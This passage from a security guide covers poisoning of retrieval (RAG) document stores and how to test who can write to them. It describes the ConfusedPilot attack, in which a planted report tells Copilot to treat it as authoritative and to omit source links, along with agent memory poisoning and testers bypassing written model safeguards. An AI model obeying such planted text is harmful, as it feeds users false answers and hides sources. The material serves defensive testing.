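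This route is hard to close because the feature often depends on outside content. An assistant that summarises the day's email has to read email from outside the company. NVIDIA therefore suggests ways to contain the outside text. The application could exclude external emails or search them as a separate source, so that they don't mix with internal results. On a shared drive, users could choose between their own documents, documents from people in their organisation, and everything. For subjects such as personnel rules, the company could keep an authoritative set of documents that few people can edit.

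The authoritative set would suit the audio shop best. If the chatbot takes refund terms only from pages that the support team controls, a customer's email about refunds can't affect the answer, and staff can still search the mailbox for other purposes. The other measures would help less. A filter on the author's organisation stops outsiders but not a dishonest colleague. NVIDIA also proposes checking that retrieved passages are on topic, but a passage with a false refund period would pass that check.

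Some companies feed customer conversations to chatbots. UpGuard (2025), a security company, found an open database that appeared to belong to a search-optimisation service for online shops. The owner had filled it with customer support chats, apparently so that the chatbot could draw on earlier answers. UpGuard was concerned that personal data could leak, but customers can also use this arrangement to add false text. A customer can state an invented policy in a chat, and the system may later retrieve it for someone else.

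File sharing is a less obvious route. According to Microsoft, when an outside AI service connects to a company's files, the user typically signs in and consents, and the service receives tokens that let it query the files this user can access. Those include files that other people have shared with her. A colleague who shares a file with her can therefore add to the collection the service uses to answer her questions, even without any rights over her own documents.

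On open wikis and public web pages, moderators are often the only check on what gets posted. Moderators of a supplements forum said people were posting text to sway AI answers, which is some evidence that real attackers use this route, although the moderators were describing the posters' aims, not a measured effect.

### ConfusedPilot: an employee with ordinary sharing rights

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo et al., 2024) tested what a dishonest employee could do with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers from a company's SharePoint files. The attacker in the scenario has no administrative rights. She writes a false sales report, stores it on the company drive and shares it with the manager she wants to mislead. The name refers to the "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer rights tricks into acting on their behalf.

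The attack failed with the false report alone. Copilot showed the manager both sets of figures with links to both reports, so he had reason to be suspicious. Once text stating that the false report took precedence over all other documents was added to it, Copilot presented only the false figures. Further instructions in the report made Copilot omit the link to the source. When the false report was labelled confidential, Copilot refused to answer questions on the subject, even though the genuine report was still there.

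The researchers then measured how quickly a planted document took effect by filling SharePoint with test documents and repeating a question until Copilot's answer changed. With 100 genuine documents on the subject and one planted, Copilot gave the false answer after 74 seconds. With 500 genuine and 50 planted, this took 406 seconds. The slowest attack, which made Copilot refuse to answer, took 712 seconds. With 500 genuine documents and five planted, the attack took 336 seconds when the attacker could read all the genuine documents and 587 seconds when she could read only half. Restricting her read access therefore delayed the attack but did not prevent it.

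Deletion also took effect late. Copilot kept using a false report for about 42 seconds after it was deleted, and false text for about 74 seconds after it was removed from a document that stayed in place. For genuine documents, the delay was around three minutes. An attacker can therefore remove the evidence while Copilot is still giving the false answer.

An index that updates less often leaves a longer gap. Suppose the audio shop's ingestion runs at midnight, and somebody changes the refund page at 23:50 and restores it at 00:10. The page history shows twenty minutes of false text, but the chatbot repeats it until the following midnight. Now suppose a vandal edits at a random time, the false text stays up for d minutes, and ingestion runs every T minutes, with d shorter than T. The chance that a run copies the false text is d/T, and the copy then lasts T minutes, so the average exposure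 is

(d / T) × T = d

Running ingestion more often doesn't reduce the average harm from randomly timed vandalism, because bad edits are more likely to be ingested but are replaced sooner, and the two effects cancel out. It does limit an attacker who knows the timetable. With hourly runs, the twenty-minute edit would stay in the index for at most one hour instead of 24.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested one product and reported delays and sample conversations, but not success rates. Mandy (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, a summary for the security company Symmetry Systems, wrote that the attack affects all major RAG implementations, a broader claim than those experiments support. Mandy also wrote that any identity that can save documents in a place the assistant indexes can attempt the attack, and this claim is better supported.

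Microsoft contacted the researchers after they presented the work at the DEF CON security conference. By February 2026, every organisation with Copilot licences could use a feature called Restricted Content Discovery to hide chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft (2026) announced an extension for late July 2026, intended to keep the hidden sites' content out of Copilot and Microsoft 365 search.

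Its main purpose is confidentiality, but administrators can also use it against poisoning by hiding sites that everyone can edit. It doesn't change who can write to the sites that remain visible, so an employee who can save a file on one of them still has the access that ConfusedPilot needed. Such controls can also fail, and Office 365 for IT Pros reported a code error that is one example. The delays measured in 2024 predate these changes and may no longer be accurate.

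### Agents that write to shared memory

Some AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, save notes. If other agents or later sessions can search those notes, anyone who can influence a note has a way to write to the store.

In OWASP's example of the invented return policy, the ticket system is right to accept the customer's request. The agent then saves its summary to the company's knowledge base, and no step checks whether a customer's statement may become product knowledge. As a result, the customer's claim is stored as a company entry with the agent as its author.

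Such an entry may take effect weeks later, as David Kasabji of the security company Conscia told O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*

OWASP recommends treating shared memory as untrusted outside input and cleaning it as thoroughly as user messages. If one agent reaches another's memory without explicit authorisation, OWASP counts this as lateral movement, meaning an intruder's spread from one system to the next. For the return policy, recording the source matters more than recording the writer, because an investigator who saw only the agent's name would find an internal author and miss the customer.

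An attacker can also ask an agent to change its own memory. NVIDIA's AI Red Team reports in *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* that it altered agents' memory and instruction files by asking the agents to use their file-editing tools. The edits helped the testers pass as authorised users. The most common failure in six months of assessments was a lack of access control on the agent itself. Several agents held an individual user's credentials but were open to any authorised user of the internal network. Anyone who can talk to such an agent may be able to write wherever that user can.

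OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes this as a confused deputy problem and recommends checking whether the person who submitted a request may perform the action. NVIDIA's testers found that the most common attempted safeguard was a written instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour. They could routinely get round that instruction, and they could also get round a second model that judged the requests. A write restriction therefore has to be in the memory store's own permissions, where the model can't override it.

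### Writers who exceed their rights

Folders are often over-shared because someone forgot to withdraw a permission. For example, an administrator might open a project folder to the whole company for a week and never restrict it again. Anyone in the company can then edit its files, and the drive records nothing unusual because the access list allows the edits. If a connector starts indexing the folder two years later, a false file can reach anyone whose question matches it, instead of misleading only the people who open it. NVIDIA found a similar problem with read permissions in its assessments, where wrong settings in tools such as Confluence and Google Workspace carried over to the RAG store.

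Upload and edit functions have a different fault, in which the server authenticates users but doesn't check their roles. For example, a web page may hide its upload button from customers while the server behind it accepts uploads from any account. A vertical test, which means trying the operation from the lower-ranked account, would reveal this.

The vector database can have this kind of gap too. *CVE-2026-25628 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes one in Qdrant, a popular open-source vector database. From version 1.9.3 until the fix in version 1.16.0, an account with read-only access could use a logging function to append text to arbitrary files. The entry doesn't describe changes to stored chunks, so it doesn't demonstrate poisoning, but it shows why a tester shouldn't rely on a "read-only" label.

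A stolen account passes the permission checks because its permissions are correct. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* describes an April 2026 breach at Vercel, a web hosting company. Attackers compromised Context.ai, an outside AI tool that a Vercel employee used, and through it took over the employee's Google Workspace account. They then reached some of Vercel's systems and stored settings.

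The report doesn't describe any changes to documents. But if the employee could edit files that fed a RAG index, the intruder could have edited them too, and the file history would have shown the employee's name. Vertical and horizontal tests can't detect this kind of attack, because they check what an account can do, not who is using it. They can still show how much damage one stolen account could cause.

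### Exposed databases and leaked keys

Some vector databases make it easy for an attacker to write chunks directly to the index. Chroma, an open-source vector database, has authentication off by default, and its documentation strongly recommends enabling it for public-facing use. UpGuard surveyed the internet in April 2025 and found 1,170 reachable Chroma databases, of which 406 returned data to an anonymous request. The rest returned an error or held no data.

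Most of the 406 open databases held only experiments, but some appeared to supply live chatbots with information such as descriptions of hotels and apartments in India. UpGuard's survey tested only whether strangers could read the databases, so it doesn't establish how many they could change. They could probably change most of them, because a Chroma server without authentication accepts anonymous writes as well as reads. In a separate demonstration, UpGuard uploaded misleading documents, removed correct ones and replaced others with text that sent users to an attacker's site.

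Later counts are higher but harder to interpret. FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* cites 2,500 Chroma servers that TrendAI Research found exposed to the internet between September and December 2025. This is about twice UpGuard's total, but the two groups may have searched differently, and the figure doesn't show how many servers lacked a login. Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP login. That count also covers other AI services, so the 2% can't be applied to vector databases alone.

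Databases other than Chroma are also exposed. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) describes scans for six search and vector databases, including Qdrant, Weaviate and Milvus. The scans found uranium-mining documents that anyone on the internet could search.

A login doesn't help if the software has a way around it. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26190* describes such a flaw in Milvus. The database also exposed its full programming interface on a monitoring port that required no login. Anyone who could reach the port could change data and manage credentials. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 fixed it.

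Tonglet (2026), in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, found that Chroma's Python server could act on part of a request before checking the sender's permission. An attacker without an account could run code on the server by naming a malicious embedding model in the request. This would normally also give the attacker access to the stored chunks. The advisory describes what an attacker could do and does not report any poisoned databases.

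Attackers can also get write access through leaked keys. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24477 Detail*, versions of AnythingLLM before 1.10.0, an application for chatting with one's own documents, could show the key to its Qdrant database in plain text to visitors who had not logged in. The key gave full read and write access. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24477* includes an April 2026 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which lists a proof of concept but no actual attacks. A search-only key would have let visitors read the documents but not alter them, so an application can reduce this risk by giving its chat function a search-only key and its ingestion process a separate key for writing.

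### Suppliers and machine accounts

An organisation's suppliers also hold copies of its keys. Heaton (2026), in *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys*, counted six suppliers that told customers about leaked secrets between October 14 and 21, 2026. At Zeabur, a platform for running applications, an attacker read about 3.2 million stored settings from 321,810 accounts. Most applications keep their keys and database passwords in such settings. Zeabur's administrator tokens had no expiry date and had not changed since January 2024, and the company missed them when it replaced credentials after an earlier breach in August. At TiDB Cloud, a managed database service, someone used stolen service-account credentials to copy internal data for four weeks.

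In late 2026, intruders broke into Qdrant, a vector database provider. Antipov (2026) reports in *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку* that they used stolen credentials, which Qdrant used to automate internal operations, to gain administrative access to part of its cloud service. There they obtained more credentials, for the systems that run customers' databases. Qdrant noticed suspicious activity on December 3, but the intruders had been inside since late November. On December 6, Qdrant announced urgent work in one cloud region to replace the machines hosting customers' databases, but its notice, *Security maintenance* (2026), doesn't mention the intrusion.

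By then, Qdrant had not established that anyone had taken data from customers' databases. It told customers to replace their keys and look for unexpected changes. Customers can reliably find such changes only if they have an earlier record of what the database held. Qdrant also couldn't rule out that the intruders had copied customers' names and email addresses, because the service did not log reads of its user directory.

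These intrusions were real attacks, unlike ConfusedPilot and UpGuard's demonstration. The reports describe intruders who gained the access that poisoning requires and used it to read or copy data. None describes altered documents or poisoned answers.

Attackers can also get write access through the connector. NVIDIA often found that ingestion used a "read" token with too many permissions, so the index exposed documents that some users had no right to see. If the connector's account can also edit, anyone who steals its token can change the originals. The wiki accepts the change, and the page history names the connector as the author. OWASP warns that machine accounts may lack the session-based oversight that human logins get. A company can remove this write route by giving its wiki connector read-only access to just the pages meant for the chatbot, which works as before.

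### Listing every write route to an index

An organisation can list these routes for each index using the steps below. The steps work backwards from the index because a list based on the official design will miss unplanned routes.

1. List every identity that can write to the index, including administrators, maintenance scripts, agents and the hosting supplier. Check whether any port on the database, including monitoring ports, accepts requests without a login.
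2. Group the stored chunks by their recorded origin and compare the groups with the configured connectors. Chunks with an unknown or missing origin suggest a route that nobody has written down.
3. For each source, list everyone who can create, edit or send text there. Expand groups into people. Where an agent or a web form does the writing, follow the text back to the person who supplied it.
4. Name the account that carries the text from the source to the index. Record what else it may do, where its key is stored and which suppliers hold a copy. Note whether the connector copies text into the index or fetches it when a user asks. A live connector has no indexing delay, but it also leaves no chance to check the text before indexing.
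5. Measure the delay in both directions. Make a harmless edit and repeat a question until the answer changes, then remove the edit and time how long the old answer lasts.
6. Find out whose questions can retrieve the content. Use the filters that the search actually applies, since the source's own access list may not have reached the index.

Suppose the audio shop has since added support tickets, a shared drive and an agent that saves summaries. Its list might look like this:

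| Source | Possible writers | Account that writes to or feeds the index | Delay before indexing | Whose questions can retrieve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | Support staff; anyone with the connector's token | Wiki connector, which runs as an administrator | Up to 24 hours | All customers |
| Support tickets | Anyone with an email address | Ticket connector, read-only | Up to 1 hour | Support staff |
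| Policy folder on the shared drive | All employees, through an old group permission | Drive connector, read-only | Up to 24 hours | All employees |
| Agent memory | Any customer whose ticket the agent summarises | The agent's service account | Seconds | All customers |
| None (direct write to the database) | Ingestion process, administrator, hosting supplier, anyone with a leaked key | The holder of the write key | None | Everyone whose search covers the collection |

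The shop should examine the agent's memory first, because any customer can trigger a write that reaches every other customer within seconds. The wiki connector is the easiest to fix, since it doesn't need to edit pages. The last row of the list is the hardest to complete, because the shop has to find every copy of the write key, including those in old backups and on its suppliers' settings pages.

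## Preparing an access-control test of a retrieval store

A company can use a list of write routes to identify who might be able to change its index. To find out who actually can, testers send write requests from different accounts and check the results. This access-control test takes more preparation than testing an ordinary website's permissions, because the tester's text can appear in other people's answers hours after the request. AppSec Labs' *Retrieval, Context and Data Poisoning*, part of a security company's test catalogue, classes poisoning tests as manual work because each involves two users and an indexing cycle.

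### The example company

Suppose the audio shop now has a support team and a repair workshop, and also runs the chatbot system for a partner shop. The partner is a separate business, so it counts as a second tenant. To keep the example small, all text comes from a wiki with three collections. The support team owns "Customer policies", which includes the refund page. The workshop owns "Repair guides", and the partner shop owns "Partner policies".

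There are five kinds of caller. An unauthenticated caller has not logged in. A reader can open pages and ask questions. A contributor writes pages for her own team. A collection owner is responsible for one collection. The index administrator runs the database for both businesses but has no say over what the pages contain. New and changed pages wait as drafts until the collection owner approves them, and the nightly ingestion run copies only approved pages.

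### Written permission and a separate copy

The tester first needs written permission from everyone whose system or documents the test touches. This is usually a signed assessment plan, which the US standards agency NIST describes in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008). If another organisation houses some of the systems, it usually has to consent in writing too. The audio shop therefore needs signatures from its own management, the partner shop and the company that hosts the vector database.

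The plan has to state that testers may create, change and delete documents. NIST gives file creation and modification as examples of activities a plan might prohibit, but a test of write permissions consists mostly of these activities. The plan should also cover what happens if testers find false text that somebody else wrote. NIST recommends that they stop work on the affected systems while the organisation responds. In a document store, stopping also keeps test pages from getting mixed up with the evidence.

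Next, the shop needs a separate test index that it can rebuild, along with a test wiki and a test connector. If the tester wrote to the live wiki, the live connector would fetch any approved test page that night, and the chatbot would have it by morning. Before the first write, an engineer saves a clean copy of the test index and restores it once to make sure the restore works.

NIST warns that differences between test and production systems can cause testers to miss vulnerabilities. For a document store, the most important settings to match are roles, access lists, connector accounts and search filters. For example, a test wiki set up with fresh accounts won't include a forgotten group permission that lets every employee edit a folder in the live wiki. An engineer can export these settings from both systems and compare them without writing anything to the live system.

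### Accounts, logs and traces

Y-Security's *Testing for Bypassing Authorization Schema* (2026), a copy of a chapter from OWASP's web testing guide, calls for two users with identical privileges in each role, both logged in at the same time. For a document store, the two users should also belong to different teams or tenants, so that the tester can check whether a contributor can change another team's pages.

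The audio shop needs nine test accounts: a reader, a contributor and a collection owner in each of its three groups (support, workshop and partner). If two people run the test, it also needs two administrator accounts, since NIST advises against sharing administrator accounts. All of these accounts should be new, and the shop should disable them afterwards. If the shop can't supply an account for some role, the tester should report that part of the test as not done, as AppSec Labs' *Authorization testing* advises.

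The tester also needs access to the system's logs and retrieval traces. The wiki's log records which account sent each request, and the ingestion log records which pages the process read and how many chunks it wrote. A retrieval trace lists the chunks that the search returned for a question. Without the trace, the tester has only the chatbot's answer, and a passage can reach the model without appearing in the answer.

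### Marker documents

A marker document is a harmless test page with one invented fact that appears nowhere else. For example, a page titled "Access test" might state that storage box KR-7041 weighs 3,912 grams. The tester asks the chatbot how much the box weighs before adding the page, to check that it has no answer yet, and again afterwards. A number works better than a colour because the model might guess a colour.

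Each attempt gets its own box number, so the tester can trace any chunk back to one account and one operation. The other operations need existing pages, which the tester creates in advance from an authorised account.

| Operation | Prepared in advance | What the account under test tries | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Nothing | Add a page about a new box | The page exists |
| Edit | A page giving a box's weight | Change the weight | The new weight appears |
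| Delete | A page already in the index | Delete it | The page and later its chunks disappear |
| Change metadata | A page labelled for support staff only | Relabel it for all customers | The new label appears |
| Approve | A draft page | Approve the draft | The next ingestion run copies the page |
| Re-index | An approved page not yet in the index | Start an ingestion run | The page enters the index ahead of schedule |

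A marker contains no instructions and no false policy. AppSec Labs' poisoning test plants a plausible document containing an instruction to see whether the model follows it, but an access test doesn't need this. If a marker reaches the live system, the worst result is that a customer sees a weight for a fictitious box. To judge how serious a gap is, testers can separately measure how often markers appear in answers.

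### A plan for removal

A tester who deletes a marker from the wiki may still leave it in the index. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) examined an open-source technical support chatbot and found that it had no process for applying deletions to its vector database. If an attacker posted text just before an ingestion run and then deleted it, the text would stay in the index. Trail of Bits rated this flaw as high severity.

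Amazon's Bedrock service, which companies use to build RAG systems, removes deleted source documents from the vector store only when somebody runs a sync. Amazon also notes that deleting a Bedrock knowledge base leaves its vector store in place.

The removal plan should name the person responsible and list every box number. That person deletes the pages, runs ingestion, and then searches the index for each number. If any remain, an engineer restores the clean copy. The person responsible also clears any stored answers that mention a box and confirms that the test accounts no longer work.

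### The permission matrix

A permission matrix records which caller may carry out which operation on which collection. OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* describes it as a table of features and roles, sometimes with data as a third dimension. A document store needs that third dimension, because the right to edit one collection says nothing about the next. With five callers, six operations and three collections, the audio shop's matrix has

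5 × 6 × 3 = 90 cells

The 30 cells for Customer policies look like this when the reader, contributor and owner all come from the support team:

| Caller | Create | Edit | Delete | Change metadata | Approve | Re-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Reader | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Contributor | Allow, as draft | Allow, as draft | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
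| Collection owner | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Index administrator | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Allow |

For the same callers, the other 60 cells are "deny" except two, which are allowed because the index administrator may re-index any collection. The whole matrix therefore has 10 allowed cells and 80 denied ones. Fourteen of the denied cells are horizontal tests, in which a contributor or owner attempts an operation that they may perform on their own collection but not on a foreign one. The other 66 cover operations that the caller may not perform on any collection, usually because the operation belongs to a higher role.

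These 90 cells test access only from the support team's side. A fault might let the workshop edit the support team's pages but not the reverse. Repeating the reader, contributor and owner rows with the workshop's and the partner's accounts adds 108 cells, for a total of 198.

### Expected answers come from policy

The tester fills in the matrix before sending any requests, using the company's written rules and asking the collection owners where the rules are unclear. If she instead logs in as a contributor, finds that she can delete pages and writes "allow", the matrix will record the gap as correct behaviour and every later test of that permission will pass.

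*Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models* (Hu, Kuhn and Yaga, 2017) uses the term "test oracle" for a list of expected outcomes that covers every combination of the variables in a rule. Its example has three users, five objects, two actions and two possible decisions, which gives 60 cases because granting and denying a request are counted separately. The shop's matrix counts each request once, with its correct decision.

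Filling in the matrix can expose faults in the policy itself. Hu and colleagues call rules inconsistent if they both accept and deny the same request, and incomplete if they do neither. The shop's rules might be incomplete because they don't specify who may change a page's metadata. The tester should put "deny" in such a cell until the collection owner decides. This follows the deny-by-default principle that NVISO's *Integrating Abuse Case Scenarios to Improve Authorization Testing* recommends.

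NVISO, a security company, writes each denial as a sentence saying what a user should not be able to do, then shows the list to the client before testing. "A contributor should not be able to approve a draft in Customer policies" is specific enough to test, but "A contributor should not be able to perform administrative actions" is too vague, because two people could disagree about whether that includes re-indexing.

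Policy forbids the index administrator to create documents, but her database key may let her insert a chunk directly. If it does, that cell in her row fails, and the organization has to decide whether to split the key's rights or accept the risk and log her writes.

### Confirming each write at three points

Checking the server's reply is often enough when testing an ordinary website, but not when testing a document store, because the store's server replies before ingestion has run. OWASP's sample program for testing a matrix is therefore not enough here, since it only compares the reply's status code with the expected one (200 for success, 403 for refusal).

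An upload can reach the index even if the sender gets an error message. For example, an upload service might copy each file to the ingestion queue before checking the sender's role. If someone with the reader role uploads a marker, they would get an error and no page would appear in the wiki, but the marker would be in the index the next morning.

A success message also may not mean that a change belongs in the index or has reached it. When a contributor creates a page, the wiki correctly reports success, but the page is only a draft and shouldn't be indexed yet. Ingestion can also fail after the source has accepted a change. In *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base not syncing when files are being over written*, a question on an Amazon support forum, a user describes overwriting files at the source. The log for one file lists 78 failed metadata updates and no chunks created or deleted.

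The tester therefore checks each attempt in three places:

1. **The source.** Using the collection owner's account, look for the page among published pages, drafts and old versions.
2. **The index.** Look up the document's identifier and the box number directly. A similarity search could miss a chunk that is there.
3. **Retrieval.** From a second account that may read the collection, ask about the box and inspect the trace.

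The identifier matters because ingestion can change the text. Trail of Bits found that Ask Astro's clean-up rules could remove long stretches of a discussion, so a document could have reached the index without its marker. At the third point, cached answers can confuse the result. AppSec Labs warns that a cache organised by question alone may give one user's answer to another, so the tester should switch the cache off or reword the question.

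| Source | Index | Retrieval | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | Absent | The write failed, if the tester has waited long enough |
| Present | Absent | Absent | The page awaits approval or ingestion, or ingestion failed |
| Present | Present | Absent | The chunk ranked too low, or a filter hid it from this user |
| Absent | Present | Present | Someone wrote to the index directly, or deleted the source page after ingestion |
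| Present | Present | Present | The write went all the way through |

The fourth row can be a normal result in some products. According to AWS's *Ingest changes directly into a knowledge base*, Bedrock customers can add documents to the index without first adding them to the data source.

### How long to wait

Even a direct write to a vector database may take time to show up in searches. A reply in *There can be a slight delay*, a thread on the forum of the hosted vector database Pinecone, puts the usual wait at seconds. But IsDown's *Increase in freshness lag for some namespaces* (2026) records a July 2026 incident in which some Pinecone indexes returned stale data for about 14 hours. During that incident, a tester who searched ten minutes after writing could have passed a cell that should have failed.

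A control marker solves most of this problem. Just after the forbidden attempt, the collection owner creates and approves her own marker page in the same collection. Once the search returns the control, the tester knows that ingestion has run and new text is searchable. If the forbidden marker is still absent, that is evidence that the attempt was blocked. The forbidden marker could still be delayed if it took a slower route than the control, so the tester should send the control by the same route where she can.

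Some databases offer a more exact check. Pinecone's *Check data freshness* explains that its serverless indexes number every write and return, with each query, the number of the latest write reflected in the results. If that number is at least as high as a given write's number, the results reflect that write, though a later one may have changed or deleted the record. Counting records is less reliable because the total stays the same if one account adds a chunk while another deletes one.

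### What a pass or a fail proves

A cell fails when the result differs from the policy. If the policy denies a write but the marker still gets into the source or the index, the store is open to poisoning. To find out whether anyone has already exploited this, the shop has to examine page histories, database logs and the documents themselves. A cell also fails if the system refuses something the policy allows, but that fault doesn't give an attacker a way in.

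A denied cell passes only if all three points are clean after the control has arrived. Even then, the pass applies only to the path tested, at the time of the test. The wiki may refuse a contributor's delete request from the web page but accept it through the programming interface that other software uses. If the shop's wiki accepts requests both ways, testing the 90 cells takes 180 attempts. The result also goes out of date. NIST describes an assessment as a snapshot of security at a given time, and an administrator can open a gap an hour later by adding one group to an access list.

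For each cell, the tester should record the account, path, time, server's reply and what she found at each point, so that a colleague can repeat the attempt after a repair. Cells that nobody could test stay marked as untested.

### Which cells to automate

OWASP attributes most authorization problems to features being added or changed without anyone checking the effect on permissions, and it recommends an automated test at each release. In OWASP's design, the authorization matrix is a file readable by both people and software, and the test program takes its expected results from it. When the policy changes, the team only has to edit the file.

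A document store needs a test program that runs in two stages. The first stage sends the requests and saves the box numbers. The second starts once the control marker has arrived, and looks up each number in the source, the index and the retrieval trace. AppSec Labs is right that a single request and response can't test poisoning, but a program can check for a known number after a known event without human judgement. A person still has to work out why a cell failed and look for unlisted paths.

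The 60 cells for creating, editing and deleting documents and changing their metadata are the easiest to automate. The 15 approval cells are almost as easy when the request is just to approve a draft, but a person should also try less direct routes, such as changing a draft after the owner has approved it. The 15 re-index cells can run automatically on the test copy, but the shop should skip them on a live system, where a successful attempt could start an expensive rebuild.

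Ninety cells are few enough to test all of them every time. With 40 collections the matrix would have 1,200 cells, and with many more variables a complete test may become impractical. For such cases, Hu and colleagues suggest combinatorial methods, which choose a smaller set of tests that still covers the important combinations of values.

Administrators can change a store's permissions without releasing software, so running the program only at software releases would miss many changes. The shop should copy the new settings to the test system and rerun the matrix whenever someone changes a role, a group, an access list or a connector's account, and after every database upgrade. A weekly run would catch unreported changes, provided the program first copies the live settings.

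## Vertical tests for writing above one's role

Vertical tests cover 66 of the 80 denied cells in the audio shop's matrix. The unauthenticated caller and the reader account for 18 each, the index administrator for 15, the contributor for 12 and the collection owner for 3.

### The OWASP procedure

The usual method comes from OWASP's guide to testing web applications, where the test for bypassing authorization has the identifier WSTG-ATHZ-02. The tester lists the functions an administrator can use and tries each one from an ordinary account. Y-Security's *Testing for Privilege Escalation* (2024), a copy of the neighbouring chapter, gives four steps:

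1. Register a user for each role.
2. Keep two sessions open, one for each of two roles. The browser sends a session identifier with every request, and the server uses it to recognise the account.
3. Perform an operation from the higher role, then send the same request with the lower role's session identifier.
4. Compare the responses. The application is vulnerable if the lower role gets the same data or a message that the operation succeeded.

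For a document store, the tester has to extend the last step by comparing the result with the matrix and looking for the marker in the source, the index and the retrieval trace.

In the guide's example, an administrator of a banking site deletes event 1000001, and a customer then sends the same request for event 1000002. The number has to change because the first event no longer exists. For the same reason, a deletion test in the wiki needs one page for the owner to delete and another for the reader to try to delete.

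Each higher role at the bank adds a permission: customers can only read, staff can also modify, managers can also add, and administrators can also delete. The shop's roles don't build on each other this way. Its index administrator may start an ingestion run but not write pages, and its collection owner may do the reverse. The tester therefore tries each operation from every role that the policy bars from performing it, including the index administrator.

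She should also vary the request's method, the word that tells a server whether to read, create, replace or delete something. Y-Security's *API Broken Function Level Authorization* (2026) recommends this because servers often enforce a restriction on some functions but not others. The shop's wiki might stop a reader from creating a page but let her replace one.

OWASP has moved these steps between chapters. In version 4 of its guide, *Testing for Bypassing Authorization Schema (OTG-AUTHZ-002)* had testers repeat an administrator's request from an ordinary account, but it had no separate vertical procedure. An undated draft on GitHub, *Testing for Vertical Bypassing Authorization Schema (OTG-AUTHZ-00X)*, put the vertical steps in a separate test. A copy of WSTG-ATHZ-02 from September 2022 includes them. Y-Security's 2023 copy of the same test does not, and they are now in WSTG-ATHZ-03, on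 privilege escalation. The current text of WSTG-ATHZ-02 still has testers check vertical access and try administrative functions from other accounts, but it gives numbered steps only for horizontal tests.

OWASP warns that identifiers may change between versions and asks people to include the version, as in WSTG-v42-ATHZ-02. Version 4.2 is the current release, and version 5.0 is in development. If a security firm reports only that it "performed WSTG-ATHZ-02", the client should ask whether that included the vertical steps.

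### Hiding a button and enforcing a rule

Hiding the wiki's "Add page" button from readers changes what the browser displays, but the server still has a function for adding pages. A reader can send a request to that function without the button, for example with an intercepting proxy, which records the traffic between browser and server and can resend an altered copy.

To enforce the rule, the server has to check each request. It looks up the session's account, finds that account's role in its own records, and saves the page only if the role may create pages in the collection. Y-Security notes that developers sometimes check permissions only in the interface and leave the functions behind it unprotected.

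The server must also take the role from its own records, not from the request. In one of the guide's examples, the page the server returns after a successful login contains a hidden field named "profile" with the value "SysAdmin". Users can edit such a field before sending it back, so if the server relies on it, they can choose their own role.

Visual inspection can mislead. A function may still be open to readers when its button is missing, and a visible button that always produces a refusal is only a nuisance.

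### Seven tests for a document store

The table lists the main vertical tests for a store. In a curated collection, such as the shop's Customer policies, somebody has to approve each page before it enters the index. The server normally answers a forbidden request with status code 403 if the caller has logged in and 401 if not.

| Starting account | Operation | Expected refusal | Sign of failure | Usual cause |
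|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Upload a document | 403, and no new file | The file appears in the collection or the index | One upload path has no check, or saves the file before checking |
| Contributor | Publish to a curated collection | The page stays a draft | The next ingestion run copies the page | The server accepts the status that the browser sends |
| Author of a draft | Approve the draft | 403, and the draft stays pending | The log names one person as author and approver | The server checks the approver's role but not who wrote the draft |
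| Contributor | Change a trust label or access list | 403, or the server ignores the field | The new value appears in the source or the index | The server saves every field it receives |
| Reader | Add a connector or start re-indexing | 403, and no new connector or run | A new connector, or a run outside the timetable | The server checks only that the caller has logged in |
| Search-only application key | Insert, change or delete a chunk | 403 from the database | The index shows the change | The key has full rights, or the server checks only that the key is valid |
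| No login | Any of the above | 401 or a login page | The change appears anyway | A path has no login check, or the server acts before checking |

### A reader's upload, from request to answer

Suppose the shop's wiki also lets readers upload private files and ask the chatbot about them. The tester uses the test copy to check whether a reader in the support team can add text to Customer policies.

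She first adds a page from the collection owner's account while the proxy records the request, so that she has one she knows works. She then replaces the owner's session identifier with the reader's, changes the box number to KR-7051 and sends the request again. The server refuses it with a 403.

Next she tries another path. From the reader's account, she uploads a private file stating that box KR-7052 weighs 4,386 grams, and in the proxy she adds a field to the request that names Customer policies as the destination. The server returns a 200. The owner then creates and approves a control page about box KR-7053, and the tester looks up all three numbers that evening and again after the nightly run.

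| Attempt | Server's reply | Source | Index, same evening | Index, next morning | Retrieval, next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader resends the owner's request (KR-7051) | 403 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Reader's upload with a destination added (KR-7052) | 200 | Present | Absent | Present | Present |
| Owner's control page (KR-7053) | 200 | Present | Absent | Present | Present |

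To check retrieval, the tester uses the contributor's account to ask the chatbot how much box KR-7052 weighs. The trace lists the reader's file, and the chatbot answers 4,386 grams. The cell for a reader creating text in Customer policies therefore fails, even though the server refused the obvious request. The ingestion process skips drafts, but the uploaded file had no draft status and was treated as approved.

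This example follows a real flaw in Open WebUI, an open-source chat application whose users can share document collections. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3593* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, describes how users with read-only access could add files to a collection. The normal function for adding a file blocked them, but the upload function took the collection's identifier from the request and recorded the file as part of the collection before checking whether the user could write to that collection in the vector database. When the check failed, the software logged a warning but left the file in the collection.

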